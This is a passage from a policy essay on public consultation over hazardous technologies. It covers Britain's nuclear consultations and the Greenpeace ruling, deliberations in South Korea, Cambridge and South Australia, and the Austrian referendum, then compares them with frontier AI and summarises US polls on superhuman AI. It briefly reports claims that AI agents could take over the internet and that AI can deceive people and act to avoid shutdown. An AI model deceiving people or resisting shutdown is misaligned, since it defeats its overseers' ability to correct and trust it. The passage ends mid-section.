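The 2006 consultation failed mainly on the requirement to give people enough information for an intelligent reply. The consultation document read like a list of issues and contained no proposal. It had almost nothing of substance on cost and waste, the two obstacles ministers had named in 2003. The useful information on both came out after the consultation closed. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), from the barristers' chambers that supplied one of Greenpeace's lawyers, adds that the government's committee on radioactive waste published its draft report two weeks after the deadline. The consultation document had also misled people about the committee's position. Sullivan held that fairness required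 the government to let people respond to the new material.

The judgment, *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, gives ministers broad discretion over how to consult, especially when consulting the whole adult population. A consultation can nearly always be improved in hindsight, but it is unlawful only if something went "clearly and radically wrong".

Greenpeace had asked the court to quash the decision. Sullivan instead declared that the government had acted unlawfully, according to a summary of the case by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Ministers therefore had to consult properly if they wanted a lawful policy, but they could still reach the same conclusion. The trade ministry told Nuclear Engineering International that the judgment was about "the process of consultation, not the principle of nuclear power". Blair said, "This will change the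 consultation, this won't affect the policy at all", a remark quoted in a critical history of the episode by Paul Dorfman, a researcher at the University of Warwick (Dorfman, in *Nuclear consultation*). Blair was right that the court had left the policy alone, but the law also requires the government to consult while plans are still at a formative stage, which is difficult if the prime minister has already announced the answer.

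### The second consultation

The new consultation ran from May to 10 October 2007, and this time the government made a proposal. Its "preliminary view" was that energy companies should have the option of investing in new nuclear stations. The document set out evidence on eleven subjects, including cost, waste, safety and fuel supply, and asked for comments on each.

The government received 2,728 written responses (2,043 through its website), about 55 times as many as Defra received on the Rolls-Royce reactor in 2025. Officials also held 13 meetings with organisations such as councils, unions and energy companies, nine with people living near existing nuclear sites, and nine one-day events for invited members of the public. The government counted more than 4,000 individuals and groups as participants in all.

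Gordon Brown, who succeeded Blair in June, weakened the government's claim to an open mind. In July, with three months of the consultation still to run, he told MPs that "we have made the decision to continue with nuclear power", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and the Green Alliance pulled out of the consultation in early September, complaining that the government had already made up its mind. Their withdrawal made the protest visible but removed the best-informed opponents from the last weeks. The government regretted their withdrawal and said it had still tried to answer their arguments, including the alternative economic modelling that Greenpeace had commissioned.

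During the first round, the Sustainable Development Commission, the government's own adviser, had suggested a more demanding process with nine months of public engagement. Thornton and Edwards describe a more radical option, a national inquiry in which experts give evidence and face cross-examination. Ministers did not adopt either approach.

### Nine events on one Saturday

On 8 September 2007 a research company, Opinion Leader, ran the nine public events simultaneously in cities from Exeter to Edinburgh and Belfast. It had recruited people to match the make-up of the population, and 949 took part. They watched films, read handouts, talked at tables with a facilitator and voted on handheld pads. Like a deliberative poll, the exercise measured some opinions both before and after the discussion. World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (2007) gives the results:

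| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about safety and security | 61% | 53% |
| Very or quite concerned about safety and security | 87% | 83% |
| Very concerned about new nuclear waste | 69% | 60% |
| Concerned at all about new nuclear waste | 90% | 90% |
| Companies should have the option to build | not given | 44% agreed, 37% disagreed |

The day made people less worried, but most still were at the end. A fifth had not known at the start that nuclear stations were already supplying British electricity. On the main question, 18% neither agreed nor disagreed. The seven-point lead for building would be only just outside the margin of error in a true random sample of this size, and the participants' answers were not independent, because they had spent the day talking at the same tables. In Newcastle the lead was two points.

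Greenpeace objected to almost everything about the events. In a formal complaint to the market research industry's standards body, it argued that the questions favoured building (Greenpeace, 2007). For example, participants could agree that nuclear stations "could make an important contribution" to cutting emissions, but on safety and waste they could only say how concerned or satisfied they were. The main question mentioned climate change and energy security, which are reasons to build, but no reasons not to. Everyone could see the votes as they came in, which may have influenced later ones. One participant recalled that the film set critics' views to "doom ridden music" and the government's to calmer music.

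Dorfman focuses on the handouts. According to one, a major nuclear accident in Britain was less likely than a meteorite over a kilometre wide hitting the Earth. Another, which people received late in the day, revealed that replacing Britain's existing nuclear stations would cut its carbon dioxide emissions by only 4%. Dorfman also complains that voting is almost unheard of in deliberative events. This complaint is weaker, because every deliberative poll ends with a questionnaire, though participants fill it in privately.

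The Market Research Standards Board ruled in October 2008, nine months after the government's decision, and looked mainly at how Opinion Leader had prepared the materials. The company had tested drafts on 30 members of the public and shown them to environmental groups, energy companies and unions. But the last round of comments went to the ministry, which decided how to answer them and proposed the changes. Opinion Leader approved those changes without having seen all the comments. It kept no record of who had changed what, and nobody there reviewed the finished materials as a whole.

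The Board found that some of the information was misleading or unbalanced, which created a material risk of steering people towards a particular answer. It called this "not a minor or trivial breach" of the industry's code and told the company to correct its procedures. The Board acknowledged that no guidelines for deliberative research existed at the time.

Ministers stood by the decision. In a statement carried by Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*, they pointed out that the events were one part of a very large consultation and that the Board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints. Greenpeace replied that this argument worked only "if you think the public is a small part of a public consultation". Viki Cooke of Opinion Leader rejected the ruling and called the body "not competent to assess" deliberative methods, according to Research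 Live's *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods* (2008).

A modest bias could account for a seven-point lead, although the ruling does not show that fair materials would have produced a majority against building, and nobody reran the events to find out. The most damaging detail is that the ministry whose proposal participants were judging had the final say over what they read.

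### What the two consultations changed

In January 2008 the government adopted the same policy it had announced in July 2006. Companies could build new nuclear stations, and the government would help by simplifying planning and regulation. Ministers had told respondents from the beginning that they would give more weight to arguments than to numbers, and they repeated in the white paper that the consultation "was not a referendum". The consultation events produced a small plurality in favour, so ministers never had to say what they would have done if a clear majority had been opposed.

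The published reasons did improve. In 2006 people could hardly argue about cost or waste because the government had told them so little about either. For each subject, the 2008 white paper gives the government's original view, the main objections and a reply. Officials also published nearly all the responses and did extra modelling of a future without new nuclear stations. Opponents could now find and challenge weak points in the calculations. That was more useful to them than the process in 2026, when Defra published its weighing of the Rolls-Royce reactor's benefits and harms only after making the decision.

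The effect on conditions is harder to judge. Ministers accepted that public concerns "do not arise from a lack of knowledge" and that many people would support nuclear power only if the government dealt with those concerns. They promised three things in response:

- a clear strategy for managing waste in the long term
- a law obliging operators to set aside enough money for decommissioning and their full share of waste costs
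- more resources for the nuclear safety inspectorate

At least one of these was not new, since a handout at the September events already described a fund that operators would build up over a station's life "just like a pension plan". The consultation may have made the fund politically harder to drop, and Parliament did legislate for such funds later in 2008. The promise on waste has produced less. Eighteen years later, Defra could only tell worried respondents that the search for a burial site had begun.

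The clearest effect was that the court case delayed a lawful decision by 18 months. The delay probably made little difference, given how late EDF committed to Hinkley Point C. The government might also have avoided it by publishing in early 2006 the information it published in 2007.

According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation exercises, it is difficult to tell whether the events influenced policy. That is a fair assessment of the events, but the evidence supports a firmer conclusion about the process as a whole. Greenpeace's lawsuit led the government to give better reasons for its policy, and the consultation responses that followed changed little else. Courts can make a government explain its decision and listen to the public, but cannot make it change its mind.

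The white paper also promised to consult on "any draft Justification decision". Ministers did so for the first three reactor designs but not for the fourth. It is doubtful that such an old commitment legally binds a later government, although Defra had made a new promise in 2025.

### Fewer chances to object

The national decision mattered even more because Parliament was limiting what objectors could argue later. Carnwath (2010), the judge in a case about Heathrow's third runway, explains in *London Borough of Hillingdon & Ors* how the Planning Act 2008 did this. Ministers set national policy in a statement, after consulting the public and putting it before Parliament. Whoever then decides on a particular project may disregard objections to the merits of that policy. Someone at a hearing on a nuclear station can still raise traffic or flooding, but officials may ignore an argument that Britain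 does not need the station.

This arrangement has a sensible purpose. Ministers complained that planning inquiries debated the need for new infrastructure and the safety of proven technology from scratch every time, and that the decision on Heathrow's fifth terminal had taken seven years. But the arrangement also makes the one consultation in which people can question the policy itself much more important.

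In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes the remit as a chance to improve delivery without compromising safety. The taskforce called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations, including the simpler justification procedure described above. The government accepted them in principle and published its plan in March 2026, on the day it approved the Rolls-Royce reactor.

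In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promise to carry out the reforms by the end of 2027. A new commission will settle disagreements between regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, will also be able to consider economic growth, climate and national security. Ministers will change the rules on legal costs for people who challenge projects in court, to favour cases with merit. Starmer says that no one involved should go ahead with a decision that adds cost and delay "with little meaningful benefit". He has reason to complain, because Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995.

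Campaigners who meet the regulator through the ONR-NGO Forum, which represents about 25 local and national groups, replied to the taskforce's interim report. The taskforce had asked whether national policy could allow a fleet of similar reactors to be approved together. The campaigners opposed blanket approval for a class of reactors, arguing that a remote body would then decide much of each case and local people "would have even less say". They also rejected the taskforce's talk of "vexatious" legal challenges, because claimants already need a judge's permission to proceed. They believed the developer of Sizewell C had provoked a lawsuit by submitting immature plans and ignoring residents who pointed out the gaps.

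The campaigners' best evidence comes from a survey for the regulator, in which 72% of the people and organisations that deal with it called its approach proportionate and 9% disagreed. That undercuts the claim that excessive regulation is obvious to everyone in the industry, though it concerns the regulator's conduct and not the number of approvals a developer needs. The campaigners have a stronger argument that justification exists to test claims such as "nuclear technology is critical to the UK's future", which the taskforce had assumed from the start. Most reforms in the government's plan would shorten the stages at which a member of the public can make that argument, and none in Starmer's summary of the plan adds a stage.

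### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

No government has asked its public whether companies should build frontier AI, so Britain's experience of consulting the public on nuclear power is one of the closest precedents, though it is a poor match in some respects.

A national consultation can reach most, but not all, of the people a British reactor endangers. Those nearest the reactor bear most of the danger, but fallout can also harm people in other countries. Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, led to restrictions on sheep farms in Wales, Cumbria and Scotland that lasted until 2012, and those farmers had no say in building it. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, living far away would not protect anyone, and the British are less than 1% of humanity. A British consultation on AI would therefore reach a much smaller share of the people at risk.

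Radiation is also far easier to measure than the danger from a frontier model. British regulators use a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from nuclear sites, less than a hundredth of the average dose from all sources. The government thinks the target is too strict and has asked experts to review how the industry defines tolerable risk. Both sides agree on the unit and roughly on the amount of radiation. For loss of control over AI, informed estimates of the probability range from almost zero to more than one in ten, and there is no unit for recording a near miss.

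The handout about the meteorite shows that the chance of a major reactor accident lies somewhere between these cases. A precise-sounding comparison can hide how uncertain an estimate is. Consultation can still be useful when estimates are uncertain. Sullivan faulted the government for asking people's opinion in 2006 while leaving out what it did know, not for failing to know what nuclear waste would cost. An AI consultation that withheld the companies' own test results would repeat that mistake.

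Reactor designers settle the design before construction, so regulators can study the drawings for years, and the finished reactor should behave much as they predict. A company that trains a model chooses the data, method and amount of computing power in advance, but finds out what the model can do by testing it afterwards. If the public commented before training, they would be judging a plan, but by the time of a consultation before release, the model would already exist and could be stolen. Justification involves one decision per reactor design, whereas a frontier model would need at least two, one before pretraining and another once the company knew what the model could do.

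The industry's trade body applies for approval of a new reactor because the law forbids anyone to operate one without approval. Nobody has to apply to train a frontier model in Britain or the United States, so a government copying the nuclear process would first have to require developers to apply. Even then, critics would be at a disadvantage. Greenpeace could commission its own analysis of nuclear costs because economists outside the industry understand reactors and have decades of data on them. Outside experts can test a released AI model, but before training they depend almost entirely on what the company chooses to disclose. Critics also could not rely on legitimate expectation, which binds only public bodies, so nobody could have used it to enforce OpenAI's abandoned plan to let people around the world elect representatives to its governance.

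AI developers would object first that consultation is too slow. The Rolls-Royce reactor waited 20 months between application and approval, and the AP1000 and the EPR took about two years. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is less time than any of these approvals took. But public consultation caused very little of the delay. It took eight weeks of the Rolls-Royce reactor's 20 months, only slightly longer than the pause of at least six weeks that Anthropic imposed on its own next model.

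A government could save more time by consulting once on the rules for a whole class of models, such as how capable they may become before particular safeguards are ready. Companies would then apply under rules that the public had already discussed. The nuclear campaigners' objection to approving reactors as a fleet would apply with more force to AI. Light water reactor technology is some 70 years old, and a new design brings few surprises, while a new generation of frontier models can do things that nobody considered when commenting on the rules for the last one.

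## Have citizens ever decided whether a hazardous technology goes ahead?

British ministers consulted the public about nuclear power but kept the decision for themselves. Governments in South Korea, South Australia, Austria and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have come closer to letting citizens decide. Each put a question about a hazardous technology to ordinary people and eventually did what they said. Citizens approved the technology in South Korea and Cambridge and refused it in South Australia and Austria. Only the Austrian vote was legally binding, and politicians in one of the other three places at first tried to ignore the answer.

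### South Korea, 2017: two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap two reactors under construction near Ulsan, Shin-Gori 5 and 6 (also spelt Shin-Kori). The state-run builder had finished almost 30% of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion), according to Jung's *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (2017). The company's board suspended construction in July. Objectors included nuclear engineers, the company's union, construction firms and residents near the site, according to *Energy policy at a crossroads in the Republic of Korea*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Moon had already announced that the public would decide, and promised to follow the result "no matter what".

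The government asked citizens only whether to resume work on these two reactors, not whether South Korea should use nuclear power. Campaigners in Seoul interviewed for Huang, Chen and Park's *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (2021) said that the president's office had planned the exercise without consulting anti-nuclear groups. The office allowed three months, so that the answer would arrive in time for the energy ministry's next electricity plan. A committee of nine, none of them nuclear specialists aligned with either camp, ran the process. Both camps saw the list of candidates beforehand and could strike out people they objected to.

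The committee used a version of the deliberative poll. According to Participedia, interviewers telephoned about 20,000 people, chosen at random within 160 groups defined by region, sex and age, and 5,981 were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 of them to match everyone telephoned in sex, age and opinion of the reactors. Balancing by opinion was sensible because people who volunteer to spend a weekend on nuclear power may well have stronger views than their neighbours. On 16 September, 478 came to an orientation day, and 471 stayed to the end.

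The participants had 33 days to learn about the subject. The committee posted each of them a 70-page book. It wrote two chapters, on the process and on nuclear power, and supporters and opponents of the reactors wrote one each. The supporters' chapter came first in half the copies and the opponents' in the other half. Experts checked the numbers in both camps' chapters but not the other claims. Participants also had eleven online lectures, five from each camp, and could send in questions. From 13 to 15 October they met in Cheonan for three sessions on the general case, safety and the economy, and a fourth for final discussion. In each session the two camps gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group then put one question to each camp. A speaker had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to rebut, and the first speaker had one minute to reply.

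The committee surveyed people by telephone, at the orientation, when the forum opened and when it closed. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 36.6% in the telephone survey to 44.7% when the forum opened and 57.2% when it closed. Support for stopping also rose, from 27.6% to 30.7% and then 39.4%. When the committee made everyone choose at the end, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to stop. The number of undecided people fell from about 130 at the start of the three-day forum to about 13 at its end (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019, *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*).

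These figures suggest that the deliberation changed the balance of opinion less than the headline implies. Among people who had a view, 57% favoured finishing the reactors in the telephone survey, and 59% did both when the forum opened and when it closed. The undecided split in about the same proportions as everyone else. Individuals certainly changed their minds, including many people in their twenties and thirties, according to the committee's chair. A government that only wanted to know which side would win could have learned that from the telephone survey. But the survey could not have shown how people would decide after hearing the arguments, which is the better basis for a decision, or what else they would ask for.

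Asked about nuclear power in general, 53.2% of participants wanted the country to reduce it, 35.5% to keep it at the same level and 9.7% to expand it. They rated safety as their most important concern, at 6.7 out of 7, but a majority still voted to resume construction. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that they wanted less nuclear power in the long run but thought that alternatives could not replace it soon. Moon accepted both the vote to build and the preference for less nuclear power, and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. Construction resumed, and the government announced a plan to cut the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. Moon's successor abandoned the phase-out after the 2022 election.

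Supporters of the reactors complained about the materials and the committee. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) said its side had raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter, of which the opponents accepted two and addressed five in footnotes. The delegation for resuming construction (2017) protested that the committee had asked the government to keep its research institutes and the reactor company out of the campaign, while the government kept publicising its policy of phasing out nuclear power. Some commentators also thought halting construction beforehand had put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors. These complaints carried much less weight after the pro-nuclear side won. Huang and colleagues think the opponents were the disadvantaged side, because the pro-nuclear side had funding, friendly experts and the media to help spread its message.

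Participants liked the materials but wanted more time to talk, according to Participedia. Groups of ten had an hour, and they spent part of it agreeing on their one question. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) suggests that timing also affected answers. When the final survey asked what the government should do next, participants' written requests included 189 mentions of local residents, companies or land, though the lectures and debates had hardly touched on these. Just before that survey, a speaker for the opponents had raised the plight of residents near nuclear plants. The paper attributes the requests to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one heard last, but participants may simply have learned something they thought important. The speaker's side lost the main vote, 275 to 196.

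People living near the reactors were the most obvious omission. Anti-nuclear groups had asked for extra places for them and for young people, and the committee refused. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) lists this as one of the exercise's limits. James Fishkin, who devised the method, had argued in *Why deliberative polling?* that it can "put the whole country in one room". But a panel of 471 that mirrors South Korea's population has about eleven people from Ulsan. Whether that is unfair depends on what the panel was deciding, because the electricity was for everyone while the danger of an accident fell mainly on people nearby, many of whom also expected jobs.

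Other critics thought Moon should have decided. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019), an evaluation that the government commissioned from researchers at Hanyang University, records the charge that the poll was a way of dodging responsibility. It also records the question of why randomly chosen citizens should speak for a country with an elected president and parliament. Huang and colleagues point out that either outcome suited Moon. If the panel stopped the reactors, he would have kept his promise, and if it did not, he could drop the promise and blame nobody. That describes his incentives fairly, but he had won with 41% of the vote on a long list of promises, so the poll was better evidence than his election of what South Koreans wanted done with the two reactors. Moon's public promise to obey the poll probably helped too. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee,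 2021) compared two Korean energy deliberations and concluded that such exercises work better when participants can expect the government to accept the result.

### Cambridge, 1976–77: gene splicing at Harvard

In 1976 Harvard University planned a special laboratory for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists had ended their voluntary pause on such work at the Asilomar conference the year before, but some Harvard biologists still feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June. On the same day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released national safety rules for such experiments. The hearing opened with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

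A fortnight later, after a second crowded hearing, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the experiments that the NIH thought more dangerous. *Current Opinion*, from the radical scientists' organisation Science for the People, calls it a "good faith" moratorium. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and asked it whether the proposed research might harm public health within the city. This excluded wider objections, such as that scientists should not be combining species at all.

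According to Cambridge Day, the board had seven members, including a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbons, a scholar of urban development and a physician. A newspaper report from the time puts the number at eight. None of the members had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard scientists for and against the laboratory. Their information therefore came mostly from the two sides, and they had far longer to question it than the Koreans did.

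The board unanimously recommended that recombinant DNA research go ahead, provided that scientists took precautions beyond those the NIH required. Its chair, Daniel Hayes, presented the verdict to the council in January 1977. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by another 90 days and got 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). In February the council turned the recommendations into law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The moratorium had lasted about seven months. The added precautions included safety training for everyone doing the research and seats for laboratory technicians, as well as scientists, on the committees that oversaw it (National Library of Medicine).

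The council adopted the board's advice but could have rejected it. The verdict disappointed opponents, and George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize, still opposed the research afterwards. The account in Cambridge Day gives some support to the common worry that lay panels reward whoever argues best, since the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case. The existing data also supported them. As far as anyone knows, the research has caused no epidemic in the fifty years since, so the board seems to have judged the danger well.

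*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), from Boston's public broadcaster GBH, credits the first hearing at City Hall with helping the city become a world centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, but a seven-month delay and local rules did not drive them away.

### South Australia, 2016: other countries' nuclear waste

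In May 2016 a royal commission, an official inquiry appointed by the state government, recommended that South Australia consider storing nuclear waste from abroad to earn money. The plan covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, the most dangerous kind, and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. According to Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, the commission's members had a strong pro-nuclear bias, yet it rejected almost every other proposal it considered because the economics were poor.

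The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, then began a consultation in three stages. First, a citizens' jury of 50 people chose which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions around the state. Finally, the government asked a second citizens' jury, of about 350 people, in what circumstances, if any, the state could agree to store and dispose of other countries' waste. The wording encouraged jurors to set conditions, though "if any" allowed them to refuse.

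The large jury sat for six days over three weekends in October and November. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that the jury heard more than 100 witnesses, including experts on safety, economics and the environment, and representatives of Aboriginal communities. On 6 November it gave Weatherill a 50-page report. Two thirds of the jurors did not want the state to take the waste "under any circumstances". The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) reports that their reasons included doubts about economics and safety, lack of trust, and lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal elders. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) says that jurors also had little faith in the commission's whole concept.

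Most jurors did not live where the waste would go. Many of them treated the refusal of the people most closely concerned as a reason for everyone to refuse, though they could have reasoned that the whole state would gain from the income. Consent plays the same role in philosophers' arguments about imposed risk.

The verdict did not bind Weatherill, who said the debate was not over and all views in the community counted. He suggested a state referendum, but a Greens member of the upper house calculated that the government lacked the votes to call one (Indymedia linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?* reproduces the exchange). The opposition Liberal Party had turned against the plan within about a week of the jury's report, and the head of the state's business lobby said the Liberals and the jury had killed it. By mid-2017 Weatherill agreed that it was dead, according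 to an article reposted by Indymedia linksunten. The jury had mattered, though perhaps mostly because it gave the opposition a good reason to withdraw. If both main parties had still wanted the waste, the government might well have continued with the plan.

Critics on both sides attacked the jury. Green saw it as part of an attempt to manufacture support for the dump. If that was the aim, it failed. *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, published by the nuclear industry outlet World Nuclear News, objected that the "random" jury favoured people who had opted in. That is a weakness, and the obvious remedy was to balance the jury by opinion, as the Korean committee did. However, it would take a large bias to turn majority support into a two-thirds refusal.

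### Austria, 1978: a finished power station

By 1978 Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, 35 kilometres west of Vienna, and the plant needed only permission to start. The Social Democrats, governing alone under Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, wanted to open it. The conservative People's Party had also backed the project but withdrew its support in 1977 as an anti-nuclear movement grew. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* credits the protests, which included a hunger strike in front of parliament, with forcing Kreisky to hold a referendum. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* attributes the referendum proposal to the Social Democrats' own youth organisation.

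Parliament passed a law on 7 July 1978 to allow the plant to open, and the ballot asked whether that law should take effect. The question was precise, and voters could not attach conditions to their answer. Nobody gave them a common set of facts, whereas the organisers in South Korea did. Voters learned about nuclear power from the parties, the campaigners and the newspapers, including the popular tabloid *Kronen Zeitung*, which sided with the opponents. The referendum also became a vote on Chancellor Kreisky, who hinted that he might resign if he lost. The House of Austrian History notes that this made People's Party politicians especially keen to defeat the plant.

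On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of Austrian voters rejected opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* gives totals of about 1.61 million against and 1.58 million in favour, a gap of some 30,000 votes. If 15,000 people, 0.3% of the electorate, had voted the other way, the plant would have opened. Turnout was about 64%, so fewer than a third of eligible Austrians voted to stop it. The result was binding because it kept the law passed by parliament from taking effect, and in December parliament banned nuclear power stations altogether. *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's own website, puts the cost of Zwentendorf at 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros, including the years of maintenance before its owners gave up in 1985.

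The referendum was arguably not a clean measure of opinion on nuclear power, because some conservatives presumably voted no to hurt Kreisky and some Social Democrats may have voted yes to save him. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980), a paper from the market research company GfK, reports that the result surprised Austria's politicians. Kreisky did not resign, and six months later his party won 51% of the vote, its best result ever, so Austrians were able to reject his power station and still keep him in office. Arguments about opening the plant continued until the Chernobyl accident in 1986, after which hardly anyone in Austrian politics wanted it.

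### When citizens said yes and when they said no

In each case a politician had a clear preference and the citizens decided against it:

| Case | What the politician wanted | What citizens decided | Legal force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Moon had promised to scrap the reactors | Finish them, then reduce nuclear power | None, but Moon had promised to obey | 4 months from announcement to verdict |
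| Cambridge | Vellucci wanted a longer ban | Allow the research, with extra safeguards | None until the council made it law | 4 months of meetings |
| South Australia | Weatherill kept the waste plan open | Refuse under any circumstances | None | 6 days, after months of public sessions |
| Austria | Kreisky wanted to open the plant | Refuse | Binding | 4 months from law to vote |

In these four cases, two politicians hoped to proceed and two to stop, and all four lost. Public participation often looks like a way to get approval, but these cases don't fit that suspicion as well as Britain's events in September 2007, where the ministry had the last word on the handouts. Selection could partly explain this, because a panel that agrees with its sponsor attracts little notice and few historians. Politicians may also give a question away only once they are already losing control of it. Moon faced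 angry unions and engineers, and Kreisky had lost the support of the other main party. Either way, citizens who hear a real argument can be hard to steer.

The two approvals came with conditions. The Cambridge board asked for stricter rules than the national ones and got them. Korean participants approved two reactors but asked for fewer in future, and many wrote recommendations to the government on safety and local residents. Both groups were also judging limited proposals that were already familiar in outline. South Korea had run reactors since the 1970s, and the NIH had just written rules for recombinant DNA. The Cambridge council could also have halted the research again if it had begun to look dangerous.

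Austrians and South Australians refused outright. The ballot paper gave Austrians no way to approve with conditions, which may have lost the plant the few votes it needed. But the South Australian question invited conditions, and two thirds of the jury would not name any. The jury's report suggests that they doubted the economic case and did not trust the people who would have to honour the conditions. High-level waste also stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so a mistake would be hard to undo. In both places the government asking the question plainly wanted a yes, and the main opposition party came out against the project.

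Some other explanations fit less well. Money already spent does not account for the difference, since Koreans finished reactors that were less than a third built while Austrians abandoned one that was complete. The use of deliberative polling does not account for it either, since participants in a Japanese deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, moved towards abolishing it. However, Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, notes that the Japanese sample was far less representative than the Korean one, the two camps played no part in the process and the government was much less committed to the outcome. Citizens who said yes were also not indifferent to danger. Kim and colleagues found that Koreans who cared most about a stable, cheap supply of electricity tended to vote for the reactors and those who cared most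 about safety and the environment against, but the panel as a whole ranked safety highest.

Four cases are too few to prove any of this. At most, they suggest that people will accept a hazard when they can set terms and trust that the terms will be kept, and that otherwise they may refuse a profitable one.

All four risks were local or national, so the people who decided were roughly the people who would suffer. The Cambridge board, however, had to consider only the health of people in Cambridge, although an escaped microbe could have spread beyond the city. Austria's refusal prevented one reactor from operating near Vienna, but in 1985 Czechoslovakia opened a nuclear station at Dukovany, less than 50 kilometres from the Austrian border, and Austrians had no vote on it. Still, the danger from a reactor fell with distance, and keeping Zwentendorf closed removed the danger from that plant.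 If one country's citizens rejected a frontier AI model and a company in another country trained a similar one, those citizens would face much the same catastrophic risk as if they had approved it.

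## What do people say when asked about building more powerful AI?

No government has asked its citizens whether a company should build a more powerful AI model, the way South Korea asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Pollsters have asked Americans versions of this question many times since 2025, and most respondents want AI development to slow down. Universities, a patients' organisation and an American county have also convened small groups to study AI for several days, but those groups discussed other topics, such as hospital software and jobs.

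### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that his organisation had asked humanity, referring to a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute published the results on 19 October, three days before it released the Statement on Superintelligence.

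Respondents first read a description of the technology, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. They read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and could improve itself, and that many researchers think it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

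When respondents then chose among several positions on developing superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Sixteen per cent were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it and 40% would allow it only after proof of safety.

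The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% oppose superhuman AI under present conditions. That figure is accurate, but it combines the 30% who reject superhuman AI outright with the 34% who would accept it if it were proven safe. If it were proven safe and people kept to their answers, at least half the sample would accept it.

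Most respondents also thought that solving major scientific problems (67%) and ending disease, ageing and death (58%) were good reasons to develop superhuman AI. Similarly, 66% thought that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it, but 23% called it a bad reason. Some of that 23% may have thought the danger too remote to matter, but others were probably confused by the double negative in "a bad reason not to".

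Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a quiz, scored out of 16, on what AI can already do. Among people with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of people with low scores. The institute concludes that people who know more want tighter safeguards. However, the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which weakens this conclusion. People who already fear AI are likely to answer yes to both, so some of the high scores may reflect worry rather than knowledge.

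People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who work in AI. Yet the most popular approach among AI workers was "heavily regulated development", so some must have supported both. This is a well-known pattern in polling, where many people agree with any option that sounds reasonable.

### Polls in 2026

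The AP-NORC poll of late September 2026 has the strongest sample because its 2,140 adults belong to a randomly recruited panel, whereas anyone can volunteer for many online panels. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

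That poll was about pace, and it is possible to dislike the pace of something and still want it. Other pollsters asked more directly about building:

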